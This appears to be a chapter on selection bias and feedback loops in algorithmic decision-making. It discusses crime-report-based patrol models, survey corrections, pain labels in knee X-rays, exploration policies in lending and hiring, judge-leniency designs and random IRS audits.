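Akpinar and colleagues studied what happens to a patrol model that learns only from victims' reports when victims in some districts are more likely to report crime than those in others. They needed data on both crime and reporting for each part of a city, which are rare, and used a survey by the chamber of commerce of Bogotá, Colombia. Twice a year, the chamber asks about 10,000 randomly selected people whether they have been a victim of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

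The researchers then simulated six years of crime in the city's 19 urban districts. They generated crimes with the same type of aftershock model as PredPol's, adjusted the number in each district to match its population and victimisation rate, and randomly deleted crimes until the share left as reports matched the survey. After discarding the first 500 days, they trained one copy of the prediction model on all crimes over the next 1,500 days and another on reported crimes alone. Each copy then chose 50 one-kilometre squares a day as hot spots, about 5.7% of the city, for 189 days. The researchers repeated the whole process 50 times with newly simulated crimes.

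The set-up favoured the software, because the prediction model had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes. Patrols had no effect on crime or reporting, so no feedback loop could arise. Any difference between the two copies came from unreported crime.

The copy given every crime placed about the right number of hot spots in each district, but the copy given only reported crimes did not. With that copy, Usaquén, which has the lowest reporting rate at 13%, got on average 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims report crimes, got 126.1%, or an average of 3.3 too many per day.

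Residents of Usaquén report crimes a little over half as often as those of the average district, yet the district lost four fifths of its hot spots. The loss is so large because hot spots are chosen by rank. Only the top 50 squares make the list, so under-reporting that lowers a square's count by 40% can remove it.

Akpinar and colleagues also measured how much actual crime a square needed before the model would pick it. The average minimum was 0.27 expected crimes a day in Kennedy and 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report, so squares there needed 2.7 times as much crime to be picked. These levels are low because the simulation scaled the population down by a factor of 40. A much simpler model, which averages each square's recent crime counts, gave similar results, so PredPol's algorithm is not the cause of the disparity.

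The bias in this simulation stays constant. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but 28% of victims report it in one and 13% in the other. The first district will supply 68% of the reports every year, wherever the patrols go. In the urn model that uses only discovered incidents, a difference of that size would eventually send every patrol to one district. Victims' reports can thus stop a feedback loop but leave a serious and permanent error in place. Stopping the loop may be little help to the people of Usaquén, who remain neglected.

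Wealthy districts can lose out too. Usaquén, which got too few hot spots, is one of the wealthiest districts in Bogotá, though it contains poor neighbourhoods. The districts that got too many were middle and working class. Akpinar and colleagues suspect that victims see less reason to report burglary and theft, which make up more of Usaquén's crime. American research doesn't show a simple pattern either. In one study that they cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black and between 25% and 33% for other racial pairings. A police force therefore has to measure the bias in its own reports, because it cannot guess the direction.

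### Correcting reports with a survey

If the reporting rate in each district is known, the number of crimes can be estimated by dividing the number of reports by that rate. Thirteen reports from a district with a 13% reporting rate give an estimate of 100 crimes. This is inverse probability weighting again, using the chance that a crime is reported instead of the chance of a patrol.

When Akpinar and colleagues tried this correction, it produced about the right number of hot spots in most districts but often selected the wrong squares. In Usaquén, the corrected model selected some squares with visibly less crime than those selected by the model with complete crime data. In Engativá, the correction left the threshold further from the right level than it was without correction.

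Dividing the count for every square in a district by the same reporting rate cannot change the squares' order. If two squares in Usaquén have 40 and 30 crimes and the reporting rate is 13%, police will hear of about five crimes in the first and four in the second. About a quarter of the time, chance will give the quieter square more reports. Dividing by 0.13 then multiplies both counts by 7.7, and the quieter square still ranks higher. At Antonio Nariño's rate of 33%, the quieter square would get more reports about one time in six.

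The correction also amplifies random variation in reports. One extra report adds 7.7 crimes to a square's estimate in Usaquén, but three in Antonio Nariño. The squares that reach the top 50 from a low-reporting district will therefore include many that had unusually high numbers of reports by chance. The simulation assumed that everyone in a district reports at the same rate, but reporting surely varies from street to street too, which will add further error to the correction.

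Correcting the figures for each square would require a reporting rate for each square. The grid has nearly 900 squares, so a survey of 10,000 people would reach about 11 people per square, of whom one or two would have been victims. Surveys also ask people where they live, but police need to know where the crime took place, so someone who lives in a suburb and is robbed near the office would be counted in the suburb's figures.

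These problems are worse in the United States, whose National Crime Victimization Survey covers the whole country and is too thin for most cities, let alone districts. It does give a good idea of how much crime police never hear about. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, give these shares:

| Type of crime | Share reported to police, 2023 | Share reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
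| All violent crime | 44.7% | 47.9% |
| Robbery | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Simple assault | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46.0% | 23.6% |
| All property crime | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| Car theft | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Burglary and trespassing | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| Other theft | 24.8% | 25.4% |

Patrol software therefore learns from three quarters of car thefts but only one quarter of other thefts. The figures for robbery and rape call for caution. Victims' habits probably did not change so much in one year, and in 2024 only half of the usual sample answered the questionnaire behind this table, which makes the estimates for rarer crimes unreliable.

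The other half tested a new questionnaire, which has since replaced the old one. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), published in October 2026, gives the new questionnaire's first full-year results. These do not include the share reported to police, so the 2024 figures for that share remain the newest. Final results for 2025 are due in 2027.

Changing the questionnaire also showed how much a survey's estimate of "true" crime depends on its questions. For 2024, the new version found 28.7 violent victimisations per 1,000 people, while the old one found 23.3. Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. If victims had reported none of the additional violent incidents to police, the share known to police would drop from 48% to 39%. That is an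 extreme assumption, but the real share is probably below 48%.

Surveys also have gaps. They can't include murder victims, the American survey leaves out children under 12, and only 53% of eligible households took part in 2025. But police patrols have no direct influence on who answers, so a survey is a useful check on a patrol model even when it is too coarse to train one. If a district's share of victims in the survey is well above its share of reports, the software will send too few patrols there.

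### Whether policing changes reporting

So far we have assumed that patrols do not affect reporting. If they do, victims' reports are no longer independent and the feedback loop can start again.

An officer on the street might make reporting easier. In the urn model, reports that come in only because an officer is nearby have the same effect as discovered incidents, so a small number of them distorts patrol allocation only slightly. If an officer's presence raised reporting from 30% to 36%, the busier Oakland district from the previous section would get 57.3% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. An officer's presence would have to raise reporting far more than this to produce anything like a runaway loop.

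Policing can also discourage people from reporting crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite research by Lee Ann Slocum which found that people whom police had stopped or otherwise approached were less likely to report later crimes, especially if they were Black or poor. A heavily patrolled district would then look safer than it was, and the software would move patrols elsewhere. This counteracts the build-up of patrols that worries most critics, but it leaves police unaware of crime in the places where residents have learned to distrust them. Successful deterrence also reduces reports, and a model that cannot distinguish deterrence from under-reporting may withdraw officers from streets where they are preventing crime.

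The best-known evidence that police conduct affects crime reporting comes from Milwaukee. In October 2004 a group of mostly off-duty white officers beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, so badly that the doctor who admitted him took photographs because his injuries were too extensive to describe in writing. The public learned of the beating on 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* ran the story on its front page. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk used the city's emergency calls to examine how crime reporting changed after the story appeared.

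Desmond and colleagues counted weekly crime-related calls in 596 small neighbourhoods from March 2004 to December 2005. They projected the trend in calls before the story forward to estimate what would have happened without it, then compared this projection with a curve fitted to the later calls. They adjusted for season, neighbourhood and the amount of recorded crime. Calls did not drop immediately, but over the following weeks they fell below the projection and stayed there for more than a year. The estimated total loss was about 22,200 calls, or roughly 17% of the number expected. That figure is for the whole city, although Isaac applied it to minority neighbourhoods alone. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the loss.

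Two checks seemed to support the result. Calls about car accidents, which should not depend on trust in the police, did not fall. Crime-related calls also declined after newspapers reported a second beating in Milwaukee and the police killing of Sean Bell in New York, but they rose after the killing of Oscar Grant in California.

The political scientist Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* and found that its result depended on one unusual week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same models showed no statistically significant effect on calls. This is a serious weakness, because a point at the end of a fitted curve can bend the whole curve. Zoorob also tried methods that concentrate on the weeks close to the story. He again found no decline, in Black neighbourhoods or anywhere else, and the raw number of calls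 was stable.

Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, accepted that the week was an outlier and dropped it, but argued that stable calls were themselves suspicious. The story appeared in February, when crime is at its lowest. As the weather warmed, recorded crime rose but calls stayed flat, which suggests that people made fewer calls per crime. When they added weekly temperature to the model, the decline was again statistically significant, though calls recovered within a few months instead of more than a year.

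The estimate of 22,200 lost calls is unreliable because it came from models that included the outlier. There may have been a smaller, shorter decline, but that finding depends on how one adjusts for the season, and the data covers only one spring before the story and one after it. Even a firm answer would be weak evidence about how predictive patrols affect reporting, because a front-page scandal is very different from a police car passing more often. A force that trains its software on victims' reports should monitor whether reports fall relative to the crime that victims describe in surveys, particularly after a scandal.

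### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Researchers can test the same idea more cleanly in medicine, because they can ask every patient in a study about the outcome. Black patients with knee arthritis tend to report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Or it might come from something inside the knee that radiologists miss when they use their standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which dates from 1957.

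A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it would learn to miss whatever the radiologists miss. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study, and tested the network on patients who were not in its training data.

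They then compared patients with equally severe knee disease to see how much the racial gap in pain shrank. It shrank by 9% when severity was measured by the radiologists' grade and by 43% when it was measured by the network's score. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The network performed better partly because it was trained on data from a diverse group of patients.

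The pain scores are good labels, judged by the questions at the start of this section. Every participant was asked about pain, whatever the radiologist thought of the X-ray, so the label did not depend on earlier gradings. Pain is also much closer than a grade to what patients want treated. Grades influence who gets a knee replacement, so a grade that understates Black patients' disease can keep them from surgery.

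It is harder to establish whether groups describe the same pain in the same way. If they don't, a network can learn the difference in description as if it were a difference between knees. To do this, it would need to distinguish the groups using only their X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans with high accuracy, although human experts cannot. A network that recognised only race could explain part of the racial gap in pain without finding anything wrong with a knee. It would not help in choosing between two Black patients, so the score has to predict pain within each group as well as between groups.

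In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance. Knees don't show whether someone avoids either, so the networks must have used other clues in the images, such as signs of which clinic had taken them.

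## Randomised exploration: deciding some cases outside the prediction

The arthritis researchers could ask every patient about pain, but a lender cannot use a survey to get a repayment record for a loan it never made. To find out whether applicants it would normally refuse would repay, it has to lend to some of them. This is called exploration. Following the prediction instead is called exploitation.

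### Why a strict cutoff can stay too strict

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) analyses a lender that approves everyone whose estimated chance of repayment reaches a cutoff c and refuses everyone else. This rule is deterministic, since two applicants with the same details always get the same answer. A repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c, so a loan makes money on average if the chance of repayment is above c. A lender that knew everyone's true chance of repayment could do no better than this rule, but real lenders have only estimates.

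Kilbertus and colleagues call an update to a lending rule "non-exploring" if the new rule would refuse everyone the old one refused. If the lender starts with a rule that is too strict and retrains it after every round, a series of non-exploring updates can never reach the best rule, because everyone refused at the start stays refused. They also consider updates that occasionally reverse a refusal. If each update has at most a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that the lender is using the best rule after ten rounds is at most about 10%.

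Many learning algorithms produce non-exploring updates because they change a model only when it makes errors on its training data. If every approved borrower repays, the data contains no errors, so the algorithm doesn't relax the approval rule. Refusing someone who would have repaid is also an error, but the data doesn't record it.

A lender that starts with a fixed cutoff can sometimes still learn to make good decisions, because real loan books contain defaults and a model can extrapolate from approved applicants to refused ones. The paper simulates a new bank that sees applicants' credit scores, wants at least 70% of its loans repaid and begins by lending only to applicants above an initial cutoff. When that cutoff was 650 or more, the model that the bank then trained was almost useless, however much data the bank collected. Some lower initial cutoffs led to nearly optimal decisions. *Optimal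 Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) summarises the finding by saying that a deterministic policy "may condemn future policies to suboptimality".

The remedy is what Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Such a policy satisfies positivity, so the lender can use inverse probability weighting to estimate from its own records how any other rule would have performed. If the lender approves everyone the best rule would approve and a random one in n of the rest, its profit approaches the maximum as n grows. But the lender doesn't know the best rule at the start, and a larger n means slower learning and more extreme weights. The lender could also approve every hundredth applicant it would otherwise refuse, rather than choosing at random, as long as an applicant's place in the queue is unrelated to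 their risk of default.

The researchers tested exploring policies on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, which include whether police rearrested each person within two years. In each of 200 simulated rounds, a policy chose whom to parole and learned only from those it released. The deterministic rule did slightly better at first. After about 100 rounds, the exploring policies had higher total utility, even including their losses from exploring, and smaller racial gaps in release rates. But the test treats the Florida records as ground truth, although they probably suffer from selective labels themselves and use arrest as a proxy for offending.

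### Choosing which cases to explore

The simplest policy, epsilon-greedy, decides a fixed share ε of cases at random. The textbook version draws these from all cases, but a lender should draw them only from applicants below the cutoff, because refusing a promising applicant at random costs money and reveals nothing about whether they would have repaid.

The lender in the first section had an 80% cutoff and shut out group B after seven of ten loans were repaid, although 90% of the group would repay. If the lender now approves 50 of the group's 1,000 applicants at random, about 45 will repay. The group's record becomes 52 repayments on 60 loans, or 87%, and the lender approves the whole group from the next round. With 50 random loans, the group's recorded repayment rate has about a 98% chance of reaching the cutoff. With only ten, the chance is 74%, because at least nine must be repaid.

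An 80% cutoff makes sense if a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $400. The 50 loans then earn $2,500 on average, and lending to all of group B earns $50,000 a round. If only 70% of the group would repay, the lender would lose about $2,500 on the 50 loans every round until it stopped exploring.

Approving a fixed share of rejected applicants at random is wasteful because it treats very risky and borderline cases alike. On the same terms, a loan to someone with a 78% chance of repaying loses $10 on average, and a loan to someone with a 50% chance loses $150. Many lenders would therefore prefer to explore only with applicants just below the cutoff. But a narrow band is less likely to reveal large mistakes in the original estimates than small ones. A lender that explored only with applicants whose estimates were between 75% and 80% would never lend to group B, whose estimate is 70%.

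Kilbertus and colleagues propose a compromise, the "semi-logistic" policy. It approves everyone above the cutoff. Below the cutoff, the chance of approval starts at almost 50% and falls smoothly with distance, to 12% at two units below on the model's scale and 2% at four units below. Most of the exploration therefore happens near the cutoff, but everyone has some chance of approval.

A third approach adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's score and then follows the scores as usual. This is the upper confidence bound method. The version in Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, gives an applicant with characteristics X the score

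s(X) = Ê[Y | X] + α √((X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄)).

The first term is the predicted outcome, and the second is the exploration bonus. In the bonus, X̄ is the average applicant in the training data, and V measures how much the training data varies in each characteristic. The bonus is therefore large for people who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the data. α scales the bonus, and the study sets it to 1.96.

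The only characteristic the lender uses is group membership, and its starting data has 1,000 records from group A and ten from group B. The bonus is 0.006 for group A and 0.62 for group B, which raises group B's score from 0.70 to 1.32, well above the cutoff. The score can exceed 1 because, with the bonus added, it is no longer a probability. Once the lender has made 1,000 loans to group B, the group's bonus has shrunk to 0.05 and its estimate has risen to about 0.90, so it no longer needs the bonus to pass the cutoff.

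This method learns fast because it prioritises the least familiar cases, but it gives everyone with the same characteristics the same score. The lender would therefore approve all 1,000 members of group B at once, and if only 70% could repay, 300 would default before it could react. Updating after every few dozen decisions limits that risk. In any one round, each applicant's chance of approval is also either 0 or 1, so the bonus makes the lender explore but doesn't provide the known probabilities that reweighting needs.

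### A limit on failed approvals

None of these policies limits how much a lender can lose in a bad year. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, proposed a method that does. It caps the share of approvals that fail, which for a bank means the share of its loans that end in default. Each round works as follows:

1. The algorithm divides applicants into familiar kinds, whose outcomes it has seen often enough, and unfamiliar kinds.
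2. It trains a model on the familiar kinds, reweighting the records to correct for past decisions. The model must keep failures among its own approvals below a limit stricter than the overall cap.
3. It uses this model to approve familiar applicants and counts the approvals.
4. From that count it works out how many exploratory approvals it can afford, and draws that many people at random from the unfamiliar kinds.
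5. It observes who repays, and reclassifies a kind as familiar once it has explored that kind enough.

The budget in step 4 assumes the worst, that every exploratory approval fails. Let the overall cap be a, the limit for ordinary approvals b, and the number of ordinary approvals n. If m exploratory approvals all fail, there are at most bn + m failures among n + m approvals. Keeping that share at or below a requires

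m ≤ (a − b)n / (1 − a).

With a cap of 15%, a limit of 10% for ordinary approvals and 1,000 of those, the budget is 0.05 × 1,000 / 0.85 = 58.8, so 58 exploratory approvals fit. Even if all 58 fail, the bank has 158 failures in 1,058 loans, or 14.9%. One more would take it just over 15%. If 70% of the exploratory borrowers repaid, the overall failure rate would be only about 11%. (The published formula also subtracts a small allowance for statistical error.)

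The lender can also decide how to choose among unfamiliar kinds of applicants, as long as everyone keeps some chance of being chosen. It can favour those whom the current model rates highly, which saves money but may carry over the model's biases. It can adjust the selection for each group's share of unfamiliar applicants, so that groups the lender has neglected get more of the exploratory loans.

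Keswani and colleagues prove that, with enough applicants, the method stays within the cap in every round with high probability, and that its decisions eventually become nearly as good as those of the best rule that meets the cap. This can take many applicants, because the number needed per round grows in proportion to the number of distinct kinds of applicant, and ten yes-or-no characteristics already make 1,024 kinds. Grouping similar applicants reduces the number needed if they behave alike. The proofs also require that the bank's original rule meets the cap and that every outcome is known before the next round. The second requirement is unrealistic for a five-year loan.

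The tests were simulations on benchmark datasets, with no real loans. One used Adult Income data on about 251,000 Californians and treated an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for repayment. The other used German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, and redrew 500 of them each round. Each correct approval earned 200 and each failed one lost 500. For comparison, the researchers ran the exploring policy of Kilbertus and colleagues, a bounded exploration method by Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, and a method by Rateike and colleagues that first learns a less biased representation of the applicants. They also ran a model with the same cap and a fairness rule but no deliberate exploration, and an ideal model trained on everyone's outcomes, which no real lender could have.

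| Method | Adult: revenue per round (thousands) | Adult: approvals that failed | German: revenue per round (thousands) | German: approvals that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped exploration, no fairness rules | 71.5 | 15% | 6.4 | 11% |
| Capped exploration with fairness rules | 74.1 | 15% | 8.8 | 11% |
| Cap and fairness rule, no deliberate exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 8.7 | 13% |
| Exploring policy (some chance for everyone) | 44.9 | 12% | 9.7 | 24% |
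| Bounded exploration | −14.7 | 35% | −1.7 | 29% |
| Learned representation | −17.2 | 12% | 2.2 | 25% |
| Ideal model | 75.7 | 14% | 9.7 | 15% |

Capped exploration clearly beat the other exploration methods on the Adult data. Keswani and colleagues attribute the exploring policy's low revenue to failed approvals, but this seems unlikely because its failure rate was lower than their own method's. It probably earned less because it approved too few people. On the German data, the exploring policy earned slightly more than capped exploration, even though 24% of its approvals failed. At these prices, a lender breaks even at a failure rate of 29%, so a 15% cap gives up some profitable loans in return for safety.

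Exploration had only a small advantage over the model with the same cap but no exploration, which is the most important comparison for feedback loops. Capped exploration with fairness rules earned 74.1 on the Adult data, against 71.1 for the model that did not explore, with a standard error of about 12. The two earned almost the same on the German data. On the Adult data, the gap between Black and white people in the share of qualified applicants approved fell from 11 to 6 percentage points, but the uncertainty is also large. The simulations are stronger evidence that exploration can be done without unacceptable losses than that it brings a net benefit.

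The test schedule may have contributed to this. The limit for ordinary approvals started at 7.5% and rose each round until it reached the full 15% at round 32 of 40, which left no budget for exploration after that.

### Exploration in hiring

Li and colleagues, writing in the *Review of Economic Studies*, tested an uncertainty bonus on 88,666 job applications provided by a Fortune 500 company. The applications were submitted between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

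The researchers trained a conventional model on the interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They let two algorithms choose among the nearly 40,000 later applications. One picked the applicants with the best predictions, while the other started from the same predictions but added the uncertainty bonus. Both retrained after every 100 applicants, and both selected as many people as the recruiters had.

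| Who selected the interviewees | Share Black or Hispanic | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Company recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms appear to have picked far better candidates than the recruiters, by the company's own standard. The conventional model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the model with the bonus more than doubled it. Exploring plausibly lowered the hiring rate, which was 27% with the bonus and 32% without it, although the two rates were almost identical by the end of the period.

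The algorithm knew each applicant's race, so the bonus could have worked simply as a hidden racial preference. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the hiring rate dropped only slightly. They also tried a conventional model with a quota that matched the mix of applicants. Only about 10% of its picks would have been hired, apparently because the quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, whether or not that batch contained strong minority candidates.

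The company had never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose, so the hiring rates in the table are estimates. Li and colleagues checked them in three ways:

- **Interviewed applicants only.** They compared the algorithms' rankings with a model of the recruiters' preferences, using people whose outcomes they knew. When each selected its top half and they disagreed, the company had hired 17% of those chosen only by the bonus algorithm and 6% of those chosen only by the recruiter model.
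- **Reweighting.** They used inverse probability weighting to estimate results for all selected applicants, which produced the rates in the table. This works only if recruiters had no important information that the researchers lacked. That is plausible here, because recruiters saw little beyond a standardised online form and never met the applicants.
- **Lenient and strict recruiters.** The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters approved many more interviews than others. The researchers used these differences to study applicants whose interview depended on who read their résumé.

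The study provides good evidence that an uncertainty bonus can widen the range of people selected without a large loss of quality, but weaker evidence on feedback loops. The algorithms never ran live, so each could add an applicant's outcome to its training data only if the recruiters had picked that applicant too. Li and colleagues report no sign that either algorithm learned during the period. The algorithm with the bonus selected more Black and Hispanic candidates from the start, but the researchers did not observe the results correcting a mistaken belief.

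Exploration also cannot correct any bias in the hiring managers' choices, because a candidate counts as "good" here only if the company's managers chose to hire them and they accepted. Job-performance records might have helped, but the researchers had ratings for only 180 hires to compare with the scores.

### A lender that approved applicants at random

Lenders rarely accept a random sample of applicants because they would have to lend to people they consider high-risk (*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, 2019). In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random, including many it would normally have refused.

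Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The random sample therefore contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals. The paper does not report what these loans cost, but its profit calculations assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, figures typical of the American market. At those values, the extra bad loans would cost at most about $233,000, if the lender recovered nothing from them.

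Monedo's old model was right that refused applicants were riskier on average, so the lender did not discover a neglected group of good customers. The researchers used the random sample to test how well various models and corrections worked on everyone who applies, not to train a better model.

The results would have been hard to get any other way. Testing a model only on accepted borrowers gave a misleading estimate of its accuracy. The estimate was typically off by 0.12 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to 0.01 by including refused applicants in the test and repeatedly simulating their outcomes from an existing model's risk estimates.

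The random sample also showed that lenders who fill in the missing outcomes by assuming every refused applicant would have defaulted can end up with more bad loans. If a lender approved the safest 20–40% of applicants, 31% of its loans would have been bad using a model trained on that assumption, compared with 24% using a model that ignored refused applicants. Reweighting barely improved on ignoring them. The best method, which estimated outcomes only for carefully chosen refused applicants, reduced the figure to 22%.

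The paper's main gain, about 8% more profit, comes from using the improved testing method to decide how many applicants to accept. The random loans did not produce this gain themselves, but they were needed to check that the method worked on Monedo's applicants.

A sample of this size can estimate the overall rate of bad loans to within about two percentage points, but its estimates for small groups are much less precise. A group that makes up 2% of applicants would contribute about 39 people, with a margin of error of about 15 points. A lender worried about a particular small group should therefore sample it more heavily and use weights to correct for the oversampling.

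### Lenient and strict judges

Some institutions cannot deliberately randomise decisions. A court, for example, would not release defendants at random to improve a risk model. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others, so whether a borderline defendant is released depends partly on chance.

Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and six of them miss their court date. A lenient judge releases 80, and 12 of them miss it. If both judges get similar defendants, the 20 extra people the lenient judge releases account for the six additional missed dates, a rate of 30%. The comparison lets us estimate the risk for people the strict judge would have kept in jail, without a new experiment.

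Economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extend this in their work on bail by using the pattern across many judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. This gives the average risk of a whole racial group. In the example, the share of released defendants who miss court rises from 10% to 15% as the release rate rises from 60% to 80%. If the trend continues in a straight line, that share will be 20% when everyone is released.

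The method depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail:

**Chance assignment.** The judges must get similar cases. If the strict judge handles more serious crimes, the comparison mixes the effect of the crimes with the effect of the judge's strictness. Researchers can check whether cases are similar by comparing their recorded characteristics, as Li and colleagues did for recruiters. After adjusting for the type and location of the job, they found that a recruiter's leniency predicted whether an applicant got an interview but did not predict the applicant's race, gender or education. This check cannot rule out differences in unrecorded characteristics.

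The judge must affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining the defendant. A lenient judge who also sets easier bail conditions, or orders more supervision, could change how many defendants turn up in court. This is a bigger problem with judges and loan officers, who often set terms as well as saying yes or no, than with recruiters who never meet the applicants.

The method assumes that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would release. Critics doubt this, because judges differ in what they are strict about. Suppose the lenient judge releases 25 people whom the strict judge would detain, who have a 30% risk of missing a court date, but detains five whom the strict judge would release, who have a 10% risk. The lenient judge then releases 20 more people and has seven more missed court dates, so the method estimates the risk at 35% instead of 30%. Li and colleagues found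 that strict and lenient recruiters seemed to rank applicants similarly, which is reassuring but does not prove that they agreed on every case.

**A predictable trend.** Estimating the risk for all defendants requires guessing how many of those whom no judge releases would miss court. In the example, a straight-line trend implies that eight of the last 20 defendants would. If the real number were 12, the overall rate would be 24% instead of 20%. The guess is safer if at least one judge releases nearly everyone.

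Estimates from this method also tend to be imprecise, because they depend on the small share of cases in which the choice of judge changes the decision. In the hiring study, the estimated hiring rate for borderline applicants was 8.5% among those the bonus algorithm scored highly and 6.3% among the rest. The difference is in the direction the researchers expected, but it is smaller than its margin of error.

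Without extrapolation, the method provides no evidence about people whom every judge would detain. It also works only if decision-makers disagree. If all the judges in a court start to follow the same risk score, their decisions differ less, and the court loses this evidence when it most needs to check the score.

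## Random checks in tax, customs and welfare, and the case against them

A tax agency can choose people to audit at random, an option courts don't have when deciding which defendants to release. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this to learn from the results, and keeps these audits largely separate from the ones it uses to collect money.

The agency runs operational audits on returns that look wrong and research audits on a stratified random sample. To draw the sample, it divides taxpayers into classes by income and the tax credits they claim, then picks returns at random within each class. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, put the research programme at about 15,000 returns a year, although the number had been falling and the agency was under pressure to cut it further. For tax year 2014, research audits made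 up about 2% of all audits.

The agency uses them to estimate how much tax goes unpaid (a gross $441 billion at the time) and to train a model called DIF, which scores returns by how likely an audit is to lead to a significant correction. Operational audits do not enter DIF's training data, so if the IRS spends a year auditing restaurant owners, the extra cases it finds cannot raise DIF's scores for restaurant owners. Operational audits influence how the agency draws its classes each year, but it knows every return's chance of selection and can correct for that influence by weighting.

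Research audits also produce better labels than operational audits. In a research audit, examiners check a return almost line by line, while an operational audit covers a few specific issues. A model trained on operational audits would therefore learn mostly about the problems auditors already look for. Research audits can still miss evasion, particularly by people with very high incomes.

The drawback is that most audit results are wasted, because the IRS chooses only about one audit in 50 at random and doesn't use the other 49 to train DIF.

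### One sample for two purposes

Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS staff, tested whether a single system could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much there is. They replayed the years 2006 to 2014 using only research audits, so they knew the correct result for every return. Each year an algorithm chose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000, using 500 pieces of information on each. Results arrived a year late, as they usually do in practice, so the algorithms had to choose at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated this 20 times on different subsets of the data.

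Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, works like this:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. A formula converts the predictions into risk scores. One setting controls how strongly the scores favour the returns with the highest predictions.
3. The algorithm sorts returns into groups with similar scores.
4. For each audit, it picks a group with probability proportional to the group's average score, then picks a return at random from that group.
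5. It estimates the total by inverse probability weighting.

Suppose there are 10,000 returns and 100 audits. The algorithm assigns ten audits to 8,000 low-risk returns, 30 to 1,500 medium-risk returns and 60 to 500 high-risk returns. A low-risk return then has a 1 in 800 chance of being audited, and a high-risk return about 1 in 8. Finding $1,000 of unpaid tax in a low-risk return therefore adds $800,000 to the estimated total, while the same find in a high-risk return adds about $8,300. The estimate is right on average, but a few finds among the low-risk returns can change it a lot. Setting a minimum of 20 audits for the low-risk group would halve the weight of each find there, but would leave ten fewer audits for the other groups.

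| Method | Tax recovered | Average error of the population estimate | Spread of that error between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure targeting | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Targeting plus some random audits, estimate from a model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, set for revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
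| Adaptive bin sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Fully random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The 0.4% is an average over many runs, in which overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but a real agency gets only one run. With only 600 audits, combining the average error with the spread gives a typical error of about 31% for adaptive bin sampling, which is unbiased. The biased methods were typically closer to the truth, with errors of about 19% for pure targeting and 10% for targeting plus some random audits with a model's estimate.

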